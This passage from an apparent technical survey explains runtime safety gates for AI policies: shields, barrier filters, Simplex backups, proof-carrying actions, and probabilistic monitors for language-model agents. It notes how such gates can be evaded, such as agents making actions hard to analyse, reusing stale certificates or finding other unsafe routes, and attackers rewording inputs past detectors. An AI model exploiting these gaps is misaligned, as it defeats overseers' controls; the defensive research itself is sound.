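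TorchLean reduces these differences by defining the network once, in Lean, and using that definition to run, train and verify it. It accepts certificates from outside programs only after Lean has checked them against the definition. TorchLean also includes a model of 32-bit arithmetic. Its fast routines for graphics processors are outside the proofs, and George and colleagues label them as such.

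A device can check that its weights are the certified ones by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of its weight file and starting only if it matches the one in the evidence. This detects a retrained network, but not a fault in the software that runs it. Ammann raises the related problem that regulators and customers need good reason to believe that a proof belongs to the system in front of them. If the weights are secret, a zero-knowledge proof might help, since it can show that a check succeeded without revealing them.

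### ARIA's plans for storing and checking evidence

For much larger models and proofs, ARIA wants new infrastructure built around AI agents. Ammann lists these aims:

- The system stores certificates next to the world models they certify. When a certificate fails, it supplies the counterexamples for the next search.
- A database accepts a theorem only together with a proof that passes the checker. New entries do not force it to recheck everything else.
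- Checking runs in parallel, close to the model and possibly on the same machines as the AI system that proposes the proofs.
- The database holds models, specifications and proofs as structured objects with a full history, including failed attempts.
- Each agent works on its own copy and synchronises it later.

Incremental checking would be useful for the heated room. After retraining, only the claims about the network's outputs need new proofs, as long as the network stays within 0.005 of $u^*$. The barrier function and the soundness theorem remain valid.

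Parallel checking suits certificates that consist of separate inequalities. For $10^{12}$ states, 10,000 processors could cut the verified MDP checker's time from almost a year to under an hour, if they could read the data fast enough. Proofs about neural networks are harder to divide. When PICID searched on 16 cores, its proofs for the ACAS Xu problems that all methods solved took 2.5 times as long to check. Isac and colleagues suspect this is because each worker contributes a separate piece of the proof.

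A database that accepts only proved theorems could still contain vacuous ones, so people would have to review the assumptions.

By May 2026, ARIA had committed all its funding for these tools, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Its thesis from that month presents the infrastructure as a goal and reports no finished system. UMB, developed separately, already provides a small part of this infrastructure for finite models, because a UMB file can store a certificate alongside the model it certifies.

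## Allowing or blocking actions with a certificate prepared in advance

An action gate sits between a neural network policy and the equipment it controls. The gate lets a proposed action through only if the action passes a check, and otherwise hands over to a backup controller. If the proof covers the backup and every action that can pass the check, the harm bound holds whatever the network outputs, so retraining the network does not require a new proof about its outputs.

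At design time, engineers compute a certificate for a whole region of states and prove that every state in the region has at least one action that satisfies the certificate's conditions. During operation, the gate only evaluates this certificate for the current state and the proposed action, which takes a table lookup or a short calculation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such enforcement as a complement to design-time verification, particularly where complete verification of a learning system isn't yet feasible. Users then don't have to verify the network, but they have to trust the gate, its sensors and the backup controller.

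### The time condition

Sensing, checking and switching to the backup must all finish while the backup is still safe. Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its backup is to brake at 5 m/s², which stops it in 10 metres. The gate makes ten decisions a second. Sensing and checking take 0.03 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.15 seconds to act.

If the gate lets the vehicle keep its speed, the gate can next intervene 0.1 seconds later, and the brakes act 0.18 seconds after that. The vehicle covers 2.8 metres in this time, so the gate may let it continue only if the wall is at least 12.8 metres away. A gate that only tested whether braking would be safe right now would let the vehicle continue when the wall is 10.5 metres away, and the vehicle would hit it.

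These times must be worst-case values, because one late intervention can cause a collision. A timer should also start the backup if the check misses its deadline. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that a safety case must examine everything the policy and the backup share, including sensors, power supplies and processors. For example, if the network and the gate run on the same processor, a slow calculation in the network can delay the gate.

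### A table of permitted actions

A gate for an MDP can be a table that lists the permitted actions in each state. Researchers call such a gate a shield. It works as follows:

1. At design time, a model checker computes for each state an upper bound $\beta$ on the smallest harm probability that any policy can achieve from there.
2. For each action, it averages $\beta$ over the possible next states. The result bounds the harm probability if the system takes this action once and then behaves as safely as possible.
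3. The table lists the actions for which this number is below a threshold.
4. During operation, the gate looks up the current state. If the proposed action is not on the list, the gate replaces it with the safest one.

In the machine with the states Running, Fault, Stopped and Harm, the number for shutting down in Fault is 0.02, and the number for repair is 0.0516. A threshold of 0.03 therefore allows only shutting down.

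Many probabilistic shields apply this test over a limited number of steps. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard version, which permits an action if the next $h$ steps can still be safe with probability at least $1-\theta$. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those that are nearly as safe as the safest one. The probability of harm can then exceed $\theta$ even though the shield works as designed.

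### Why a threshold for each action does not limit the total

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a road, with a harm probability of 0.0004 each time, or wait without any risk. A shield with a threshold of 0.001 per action permits every crossing, but over 1,000 crossings the probability of harm is 33%. The shield evaluates each crossing as if the robot would act as safely as possible afterwards, when in fact the robot keeps crossing.

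*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. One of its models is a device that should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The paper tested a common kind of shield, which blocks an action if it raises the smallest achievable harm probability by more than a fixed amount. With a policy trained only for reward and a limit of 0.01, the shield blocked no actions, so the harm probability was 0.479, the same as without a shield.

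Dividing the limit equally among all decisions gives a valid bound, but it would stop the robot from ever crossing the road. At 100 decisions a second, an hour has 360,000 decisions, so a total limit of $10^{-3}$ allows each a risk of about $2.8\times10^{-9}$. A single crossing has a risk of $4\times10^{-4}$, which is 144,000 times as high, so it would be blocked even though two crossings an hour would have a total risk of only $8\times10^{-4}$.

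### Carrying the remaining risk from state to state

A supermartingale makes the division unnecessary. By the barrier theorem with $c=0$, the value of $V$ in the current state bounds the probability of any future harm, however many decisions follow. The gate only has to check that the expected value of $V$ after the proposed action is no larger than its current value.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield on this principle, though they don't use the word supermartingale. The shield adds a risk level $q$ to the state, which starts at the total limit. Along with each action, the policy proposes a level for every possible next state. Two conditions apply:

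- The average of the next levels, counting harm as 1, is at most $q$.
- No next level is below $\beta$ in that state.

The first condition makes the level a supermartingale, so the total harm probability is at most the starting level. The second prevents the policy from assigning a state a lower risk than any policy can achieve there. $\beta$ must also satisfy the Bellman inequality for the safest policy, as a certificate for a finite model does, so that some permitted choice always remains. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute $\beta$ with interval iteration, because ordinary value iteration could give a value that is too low.

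The robot starts the hour with $q=0.001$. After a crossing, its new level $q'$ must satisfy

$$0.0004\times1+0.9996\,q'\le0.001 ,$$

which allows about 0.0006. After a second crossing about 0.0002 remains, and the gate blocks a third. Waiting leaves the level unchanged, so hundreds of thousands of harmless decisions use up none of the limit.

The level can also rise. If the machine starts in Running with $q=0.003$, the policy can assign 0 to Stopped and 0.03 to Fault, because the machine enters Fault only one time in ten. In Fault, always choosing repair would require a level of at least 0.0516, but the policy can choose repair with probability 0.31 and otherwise shut down, which keeps the average required level just below 0.03. The level in Fault is ten times the original limit, but the probability of harm from the start is still at most 0.003.

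This accounting loses nothing if the levels are exact. In their work on value functions, Abate and colleagues use the fact that a policy's probability of staying safe forever is a martingale inside the safe set, so its average stays constant. But no accounting can remove a risk that every action carries. In the heated room, the chance of harm is at least $5.7\times10^{-7}$ per step, which adds up to about 19% over 360,000 steps.

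### Acceptable policies that a gate has to block

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep every policy within a probabilistic limit and never interfere with an acceptable one. In an example like the one in their proof, a coin flip sends a robot to room A or room B, each of which has a switch that causes harm, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that presses the switch in only one of the rooms is acceptable, but one that presses it in both is certain to cause harm. When the robot is about to press the switch in A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in B. Blocking the action may interfere with an acceptable policy, but if the shield permits it, it must block the switch in B.

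The gate also can't wait for a request and grant it if the limit is still unused, because it would then permit the switch in A whenever the coin chose A and in B whenever the coin chose B. Risk levels avoid this problem because the policy must assign them before the coin lands, for example 1 to room A and 0 to room B.

Heck and colleagues instead build their shield from logs of the policy's behaviour. They add one logged choice at a time and keep it only if the most harmful policy the shield would then permit still has a probability of harm within the limit. In a drone delivery model, a shield that permits no avoidable risk allowed 20.7% of the actions of a policy trained only for reward. The shield built from logs allowed 65.6% with a limit of 0.2, but only 21.8% with a limit of 0.01. With a limit of one in a million, it would probably be almost as strict as the shield that permits no avoidable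 risk.

The policy can lose less reward if it learns with the shield in place. In four grid worlds with limits of 0.01 or 0.05, the policies that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained came close to the highest possible reward of 1. In two of these worlds, the robot had to learn a safe detour, and training took much longer than without the shield. Their largest test was a version of Pac-Man whose safety model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins.

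A table with one 8-byte number for each of 100,000 states takes less than a megabyte. For a continuous model, the table needs an entry for each cell, so it has the same size limits as an interval MDP.

### A filter that changes the action as little as possible

When actions are numbers, such as a heater setting or a steering angle, the gate can adjust an action instead of rejecting it. A barrier-function filter uses a function $h$ that is positive in the safe set and zero on its edge. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, describe the procedure for linear models:

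1. At design time, engineers compute a set of states in which some permitted action always keeps the system inside the set. They derive $h$ from this set.
2. At each step of operation, the filter receives the state $x_k$ and the desired action $u_{\text{des}}$.
3. It solves a small optimization problem to find the permitted action $u$ that is closest to $u_{\text{des}}$ and satisfies
$$h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-s)\,h(x_k).$$

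The number $s$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the safety margin the system may use up in one step.

In the heated room without noise, with $h(x)=3-|x-20|$, the margin at 22 °C is 1 °C. The next temperature is $12.8+14u$, so if the policy proposes a heater setting of $u=0.8$, the room would reach 24 °C. With $s=0.5$, the next temperature may be at most 22.5 °C, so the filter lowers the setting to 0.69. With $s=1$, it would allow 0.73, which takes the room to the safe limit of 23 °C. A smaller $s$ makes corrections earlier and gentler but interferes more with the policy.

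Wabersich and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on an electric motor that needs a new command every 150 microseconds. They solved the optimization problem in advance for all states and desired actions, which produced 127 regions, each with a simple formula. While the motor runs, the filter only has to find the right region and apply its formula. On a dSPACE1007 control computer, this takes at most 28.04 microseconds, which leaves about 122 microseconds for the sensors and the motor's electronics. Wabersich and colleagues do not report how much the filter reduces the motor's performance.

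In larger models, the filter has to solve the problem during operation. For a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, this took 3.4 of the available 100 milliseconds on average, which doesn't guarantee that every run finishes in time. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, point out that general solvers have no fixed limit on their number of steps, and that a solver's failure doesn't prove that no safe action exists. For problems with one safety condition and separate limits on each of $n$ inputs, they give an exact method that needs at most $2n$ steps of a simple search. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, avoid the solver by using a closed formula for the filtered action.

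The motor's model contains no random noise, so its filter does not give a harm probability. For a random model, the condition in step 3 becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{k+1})\mid x_k,u\big]\le V(x_k)+c .$$

In the heated room with noise, where $V=((x-20)/3)^2$ and $c=0.04$, this means the expected next temperature must be no further from 20 °C than the current one. At 22 °C, the filter lowers the setting from 0.8 to 0.66. The calculation is as short as before, but with this squared $V$, the bound on the probability of harm from a 20 °C start reaches 1 after 25 steps.

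### What happens after the gate blocks an action

Blocking an action is safe only if the proof covers what the system does instead. In the heated room, a gate that responds to a bad command by leaving the heater off almost certainly causes harm in the next step.

Published filters do not always meet this requirement. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) uses a fallback when no acceleration satisfies all the conditions, which respects the acceleration limits but does not guarantee that the quadrotor avoids the obstacles. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the filter may violate the barrier condition at a penalty, so it can return an action even when no safe one exists. A bound on the probability of harm would have to include every state in which the fallback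 or a violation can occur as potential harm.

### Switching to a verified backup controller

In the Simplex design, engineers first choose a simple backup controller and prove that it can take over safely from a certain region of states. The gate predicts the state the proposed action would lead to and allows the action if that state is in the region. Otherwise it switches to the backup, and returns control to the policy once the system is well inside the region.

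Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use a barrier function to prove that the backup controller is safe, then automatically derive from that function a switching condition that takes little computation. In tests on a simulated microgrid whose main controller was a neural network, the design kept the microgrid safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural network.

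To bound the probability of harm in a stochastic model, $V$ can be a certificate for the backup with $c=0$. As before, the gate keeps a risk level that is never below $V$ in the current state. It allows an action if the expected value of $V$ afterwards is at most this level, and then assigns new levels to the possible next states so that their average does not exceed the current level. If the gate blocks the action, the backup takes over, and the expected value of $V$ does not grow. The total probability of harm is therefore at most the starting level, however often control switches between the AI policy and the backup.

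In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex gate on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Their model has no noise, so the result is not a probability of harm. Proving the safe region for one backup controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The regions depend on how sharply the path curves, and the gate selects the relevant ones during operation. It also chooses between two backup controllers. In simulation, having this choice let the policy drift an average of 0.44 metres from the path before the gate intervened, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when each backup was used alone.

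When the simulator used the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead kept the robot within its limit in all 4,000 runs, despite deliberate steering faults. On the real robot, the same gate let it stray by up to 11.4 metres. The equations leave out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking 15 steps ahead, or 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within 0.7 metres in every test, but the choice of 15 steps came from trial and error, and the proof does not cover it.

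On a city test track, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver controlled the robot, and the gate checked 12 steps ahead. The gate intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path.

### Measured times per decision

| Gate | System | Hardware | Time per decision | Time available | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | simulated models with up to 87,000 states | one core of an AMD EPYC 9124 | 0.3 to 1.4 ms on average, including the simulator | no deadline | the shield built from logs let through 2% to 99.7% of actions |
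| Barrier-function filter | electric motor | dSPACE1007 | at most 0.028 ms | 0.15 ms | not measured |
| Simplex gate | delivery robot | Intel Core i7-12700TE | 0.028 ms on average, 4.13 ms at most in the tests | 50 ms | about one intervention per run |

All three would be fast enough for 100 decisions a second, but only the motor's limit covers every case the filter can meet. The robot's 4.13 milliseconds is the longest of 81,749 measured decisions and almost 150 times the average. Jäger and colleagues say this difference needs a formal timing analysis. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) similarly states that its own filter times exclude sensing, communication and actuation, and could not count as worst-case evidence without an analysis of the actual hardware.

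Without such an analysis, the robot's record supports only a statistical limit. The robot made 81,749 decisions without missing a deadline. If the decisions are independent, the chance of a miss is at most $3.7\times10^{-5}$ per decision, with 95% confidence. At 20 decisions a second, that still allows about 2.6 misses an hour. These misses are harmless if an independent timer starts the backup and the gate allowed for the full delay when it approved the previous action.

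## Producing a new proof while the system is running

A prepared certificate covers only the states, actions and probabilities that engineers put into the model at design time. A delivery robot in an unfamiliar building has no table for its corridors. If a component starts to fail twice as often, the numbers in an existing table are out of date. Some sets of actions are too large for any table. For example, a software agent that types commands of 100 characters has more than $10^{197}$ to choose from. An office assistant built on a language model gets its tasks from users, so nobody can list them beforehand. In all these cases, the system has to produce part of the proof while it is running.

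### Model checking the next few steps

Online shielding computes a small part of a shield's table shortly before the system needs it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, developed it for systems that only make a decision now and then, such as a service robot that chooses a direction at each junction. While the robot drives along a corridor, a program prepares the next decision:

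1. It builds an MDP of everything that can happen until the robot reaches the junction and for $h$ steps afterwards. Other vehicles move at random, with probabilities from a model of their behaviour.
2. For each direction, a model checker computes the probability of a collision within this period, on the assumption that the robot makes the safest choices later.
3. The shield blocks every direction that is much more dangerous than the safest one.
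4. If another vehicle makes a choice in the meantime, the program updates the result from the new state and can reuse the values it already has.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of Snake, with Storm as the model checker. They timed 200 computations for each horizon. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, none took longer than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three. Close to 30 steps, the average was above ten seconds and the slowest took minutes. They used two machines, one with an Intel Core i7-4700MQ and the other with an i5-6600, each with 16 GB of memory. An offline shield for a similar game, with a horizon of only 10 steps, had taken about six hours to compute on a laptop.

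With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded snake never lost a training game through a collision. But the rule in step 3 does not limit the probability of harm, because it always permits the safest direction, however dangerous that is. With a short horizon, the shield may also detect a danger only once every remaining action is dangerous. For example, the robot might enter a long dead-end corridor with another vehicle behind it before the collision comes within the horizon.

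A look-ahead of $k$ steps bounds long-run harm only if it ends in states that have their own certificate. Suppose that the robot has a plan for the next $k$ steps, after which a backup controller with a prepared certificate $V$ can take over. The gate may then allow the plan if

$$\Pr(\text{harm within } k \text{ steps})+\mathbb{E}\big[V(X_k)\,\mathbf 1_{\text{no harm so far}}\big]\;\le\;q ,$$

where $q$ is the remaining risk level. For example, a plan might have a harm probability of 0.00001 within 15 steps. With probability 0.9 it ends at the charging station, where $V=0.0001$, and otherwise in a busy corridor, where $V=0.01$. The sum is about 0.0011, and nearly all of it comes from what may happen after the 15 steps.

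Heck and colleagues can also extend their log-based shield during operation. Their program alternates between running the policy under the current shield and adding newly observed choices that keep total harm within the limit, so the shield allows more choices over time.

### Reachable sets for vehicles and robots

For a vehicle, a program can check a plan for the next few seconds by computing which states the vehicle and its surroundings might reach. It starts from the set of states that fit the sensor readings. For each short time interval, it computes a set that contains every state possible under the planned actions, any permitted disturbance and any permitted behaviour of other road users. If none of these sets touches the harm set, the plan is safe until its end. The sets may be larger than necessary, which can cause the program to reject a safe plan but not to produce a false proof.

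Suppose two cars drive one behind the other at 15 m/s, and the car in front can brake at up to 8 m/s². It needs at least 14.1 metres to stop. The rear car's plan is to keep its speed for another 0.3 seconds, which includes the delay of its brakes, and then to brake at 6 m/s². It travels 4.5 metres before the brakes take effect and 18.75 metres while braking, so the plan is safe if the gap is more than 9.2 metres, plus an allowance for sensor errors.

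This plan ends with the car stopped, which is suitable wherever standing still is safe. The car follows the first part of the plan while it computes the next one. If the next plan fails the check or isn't ready in time, the car continues with the old plan and brakes. Könighofer and colleagues describe a similar method called model predictive shielding, which allows an action only if a known safe policy could then bring the system, within $k$ steps, to a state where it can remain safe.

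Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so the reachable set would contain every state. The usual solution is to pick a limit that the noise exceeds with probability at most $\delta$ per step. For $\delta=10^{-9}$, the limit is about 6.1 standard deviations. If the car takes ten steps per second and always has a plan that is safe within this limit, it causes harm within an hour with probability at most $3.6\times10^{-5}$.

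For a linear model, the computation is fast. If each set is a box in ten dimensions, one step takes about 200 multiplications, so 50 steps take 10,000, which a processor can do in microseconds. Nonlinear models take longer because the program also has to bound the error of each approximation. The boxes can also grow too large to be useful.

### Rechecking and repairing an old certificate

A changed model often differs from the old one in only a few transitions. The certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues have a separate inequality for each state and action, so the checker only needs to test the inequalities whose transition probabilities have changed.

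In the machine with the states Running, Fault, Stopped and Harm, one valid certificate assigns 0.006 to Running and 0.055 to Fault. Suppose the probability that a repair leads to Harm rises from 0.05 to 0.0502. The inequality for repair becomes $0.8\times0.006+0.0502=0.055\le0.055$, so this certificate is still valid, although one with no slack would have become invalid.

If the probability of a fault instead rises from 0.1 to 0.12, the inequality for Running fails because $0.12\times0.055=0.0066$. Raising the two numbers to 0.0068 and 0.056 repairs the certificate. In a larger model, such a repair can require new numbers for every state that can lead to the changed one. If those are most of the model's states, reusing the old numbers may save little work.

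Someone also has to notice when the probabilities change. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) mentions a method that estimates probabilities during operation and periodically computes a new shield from the updated model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that learns an interval for each probability. Its pessimistic shield uses the worst values in these intervals to protect against estimation errors, while its optimistic shield uses the best values. A pessimistic shield needs no update as long as the true probabilities stay within their intervals.

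### Models solved in advance with symbols

If engineers know which numbers may change, they can solve the model once with symbols in their place. Let $f$ be the probability that the machine moves from Running to Fault. The largest harm probability from Running is then

$$x_R=\frac{0.05\,f}{1-0.8\,f}.$$

For $f=0.1$ the formula gives 0.00543, as before. A limit of 0.01 holds for every $f$ up to about 0.172, so during operation the gate only has to compare the current $f$ with 0.172. But in models with many symbols, the formula can become too large to use.

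The value of $f$ comes from measurements. If a log shows 10 faults in 100 visits to Running, the estimate is 0.1, but the 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.164. With that value the formula gives 0.0094, which is still below the harm threshold. The formula is exact, but the resulting bound on harm holds only with 95% confidence.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) extends this approach to models with continuous states. It adds the unknown parameters to the state as variables that never change, so ordinary supermartingale certificates apply. In the main example, a walker starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. Each step is the sum of an action between 0 and 0.6, a drift $u_1$, and random noise multiplied by $u_2$. For some parameter values, no policy can succeed. With $u_1=-1$ and $u_2=0$, for example, every step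 moves the walker back by at least 0.4.

Mallik and Žikelić's program divides the possible parameters into a region where success can be proved, a region where it can be proved impossible, and a small undecided remainder. For the first region, it also produces a policy, written as a polynomial in the state and the parameters. The program does all the searching in advance, so during operation the system only checks that the measured parameters are in the first region and substitutes them into the polynomial. Mallik and Žikelić have so far tested this only on random walks, and the proof assumes that the parameters stay constant during the run.

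### Actions that come with a proof

The agent can also do the search itself. With proof-carrying actions, the agent supplies a certificate with each action it proposes, and the gate only checks the certificate. The agent may find the certificate by any method, including a language model's guess.

Take the two servers from the earlier example, each of which breaks down once every thousand hours on average, with harm when both are down. A software agent wants to take one of them offline for half an hour of maintenance. The limit on harm over the next 24 hours is 0.001. From the moment both servers work again, a prepared certificate bounds the probability of harm for the rest of the day by 0.0001. For the maintenance period, the agent supplies

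$$V=0.001\,r+0.0001 ,$$

where $r$ is the number of hours until the maintenance ends. As $r$ shrinks, $V$ falls by 0.001 per hour. If the other server fails, $V$ jumps to at most 1, and because this happens at a rate of 0.001 per hour, it adds at most 0.001 per hour on average. The expected value of $V$ therefore never grows, and the harm probability is at most its starting value of 0.0006. The gate can check this in a few arithmetic operations and allow the action. For two hours of maintenance, the same formula starts at 0.0021, so the gate refuses.

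The gate's designers did not have to foresee this task. But the gate must check that the certificate refers to the current state and the current model version. Otherwise the agent could reuse a certificate from when the second server was still working. The gate also needs a way to end the maintenance on time, because the proof covers only half an hour.

The cryptographic certificates for agent actions mentioned earlier use the same division of labour. No published system yet seems to have an agent prove a bound on the probability of harm for each action in this way.

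### Where the probabilities for language-model agents come from

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies probabilistic model checking to language-model agents while they run. Its monitor describes a situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It learns a Markov chain by counting how often one situation follows another in recorded runs. In one example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 cases, so the chain gives this transition a probability of about 17%. During operation, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that the agent will never enter an unsafe situation. If this probability is below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

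Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. With a threshold of 0.9, the results were:

| Response to a predicted danger | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stopping the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

These are useful reductions, but the computed probabilities are too uncertain to bound the probability of harm. The monitor learned each chain from 30 runs. Even 30 runs without harm would only show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of harm is below about 10%. By the researchers' analysis, estimating the probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. An error of 0.1 is still far too large for a limit of one in a million.

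The monitor also adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that transitions that haven't occurred yet don't get probability zero. If the agent has left a situation 30 times and there are three possible next situations, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%. The true value could be much higher or lower.

Even with more data, a Markov chain over a few facts would leave out the conversation so far, which may affect what a language model does next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover errors from a poor choice of facts. The chain also describes how the agent behaves without warnings in its prompt, but the warnings are meant to change that behavior. And because the monitor needs recorded runs of each task, it does not yet help with unforeseen tasks.

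*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that computes an upper bound on the probability that a proposed tool call breaks a security rule, given everything the agent has done so far. The gate does not model the language model. The uncertainty comes from the tools around the agent, such as a program that detects personal data and sometimes misses it.

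Suppose an agent is about to send an outside service text based on two messages. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first message contains confidential information and 0.25 that the second does. Both messages pass a threshold of 0.5 applied to each one separately. If the two were independent, the probability that at least one is confidential would be 0.59. Without that assumption, it could be as high as 0.70, so the gate blocks the call.

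Computing the exact worst case means solving a linear program whose size grows exponentially with the number of uncertain facts. Thirty facts have more than a billion combinations of true and false. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a semidefinite program that tracks only single facts and pairs. Its answer may be too high, which blocks some harmless actions, but it is never too low.

For each tool, an engineer measures the failure rate on examples with known answers and uses the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval. The method assumes that attackers cannot influence how often the tools fail. This is plausible for a tool that receives only trusted input, but doubtful for a detector that reads text from strangers, because an attacker can try many wordings until the detector misses one.

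The bound covers one proposed action and its past, not the rest of the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, likewise found that run-time guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one of these studies, a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this result has not been replicated. If it holds more widely, a gate for software agents needs a risk level that carries over from one attempt to the next, as in the shields with a total limit.

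### How much time each setting allows

The table compares the time available with measured times from this and earlier sections.

| Setting | Time available | What fits | What takes too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 0.15 ms | prepared formula (0.028 ms), perhaps with new parameter values | any search for a proof |
| Driving | about 100 ms | reachable sets in small models; stored probabilities (under 50 ms for 32 states) | a new PRISM query for a household agent (430 ms) |
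| Tool call by a software agent | seconds | online shielding up to 17 steps (under 1 s in Snake); verified check of a certificate with up to $10^5$ states (a few seconds) | a new proof by an AI prover |
| Plan reviewed before execution | hours | new certificate for $10^5$ states (usually under a minute); GPT-5's hybrid-system proofs (17 to 47 minutes); Aleph's Putnam proofs (6 hours on average) | models too large to store |

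In the fastest version of their monitor, Wang and colleagues replaced the 430-millisecond query with a table of precomputed probabilities, which makes it another prepared gate. They also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. There it took 101 milliseconds on average, longer than Apollo's 100-millisecond control cycle, so they suggest running it only once every ten cycles.

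That delay matters because some warnings come very late. At the only tested threshold without false alarms, the monitor warned less than a second ahead in three of seven scenarios, and only 0.01 seconds ahead in one of them. At the strictest threshold, most warnings came many seconds earlier, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run.

The average computation time is weak evidence that a gate will meet its deadline. In the Snake tests, the slowest computation at 20 steps took more than three times as long as the average. Even if 200 measured computations all meet a deadline, up to 1.5% of future ones may still miss it, at 95% confidence. Könighofer and colleagues give no worst-case time and recommend their method only where the system can wait for the result. A robot can often stop at a junction and wait, but a car moving at 20 m/s would travel 60 metres during a three-second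 computation.

If the gate can't finish checking an action in time, it must refuse the action and start the backup. If it let unchecked actions through, an agent could get a dangerous action past the gate by making the action hard to analyse. The policy may also have come to depend on the gate. In one Snake experiment, a policy trained with a shield won 906 of 1,000 games with the shield and 698 without it, while a policy trained and run without a shield won 870.

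Some methods can give a useful answer even when interrupted. With interval iteration, for example, the gate can compare the latest upper bound with the limit at the deadline. The gate cannot use an unfinished Lean proof, so an AI prover suits actions that the agent can plan well ahead. The prover can then search while the agent carries out earlier steps that the gate has already approved.

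## When the real environment departs from the model

Every harm bound so far, whether engineers prepared it in advance or the system computed it during operation, describes a model. How well it holds in the real environment depends on how close the model's probabilities are to the real ones.

### How model error adds up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that in every state, under the chosen policy, the real distribution of the next state is within $\eta$ of the model's. Then

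$$\Pr(\text{real harm within } T \text{ steps})\;\le\;\Pr(\text{harm within } T \text{ steps in the model})+T\eta .$$

The argument is the same as for the error from dividing a model into cells. At each step, replacing the real distribution with the model's changes the average harm probability over the next states by at most $\eta$, and these changes add up over the $T$ steps.

A system that acts ten times a second takes $10^4$ steps in about 17 minutes. If model error may add at most $10^{-3}$ to its harm probability over that time, $\eta$ must be at most $10^{-7}$.

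Showing that $\eta$ is this small requires a lot of data. Suppose the model is perfect except that it may leave out one event that causes harm immediately, such as a relay sticking. Ruling out a rate above $10^{-7}$ per step with 95% confidence takes about $3\times10^7$ observations without the event, or 35 days at ten a second. Those observations amount to 3,000 runs of $10^4$ steps. If none of the runs ends in harm, engineers can conclude with the same confidence, without a model, that the harm probability per run is below $10^{-3}$, so the proof saves no testing for this kind of event. A model is more useful when engineers can test the parts of a system separately and reuse the data for other policies and starting states.

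The data must also cover the actions the policy will choose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a learned model predicts too optimistically. A model that is accurate on average over past data may therefore be much less accurate for the policy that looks safest under that model.

### When this allowance is far too large

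The term $T\eta$ cannot be improved in general, because the whole error might consist of extra harm in every state, but most errors add less harm than that. Suppose the expected next temperature in the heated room is really 20.01 °C instead of 20 °C. The total variation distance is about 0.0067, so the allowance over 100 steps is 0.67, but the true chance of harm per step rises by less than half a percent of its value, from $5.73\times10^{-7}$ to $5.75\times10^{-7}$.

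A better method is to calculate how wrong the model can be before the certificate's own inequality fails. A limit of $10^{-4}$ over 100 steps allows a chance of harm of up to $10^{-6}$ per step, and the chance stays below that as long as the expected temperature is within 0.13 °C of 20 °C. To prove the same limit with the total variation bound, engineers would have to know the expected temperature about 200,000 times more precisely.

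Total variation distance is useless for models without noise. If the model puts a robot at exactly 2 metres and the robot is really at 2.001 metres, the total variation distance is 1, its largest possible value.

### Proofs that cover a set of models

In a robust MDP, which generalises the interval MDP, each transition distribution can come from any given set, and the harm bound must hold for the worst distribution in every set.

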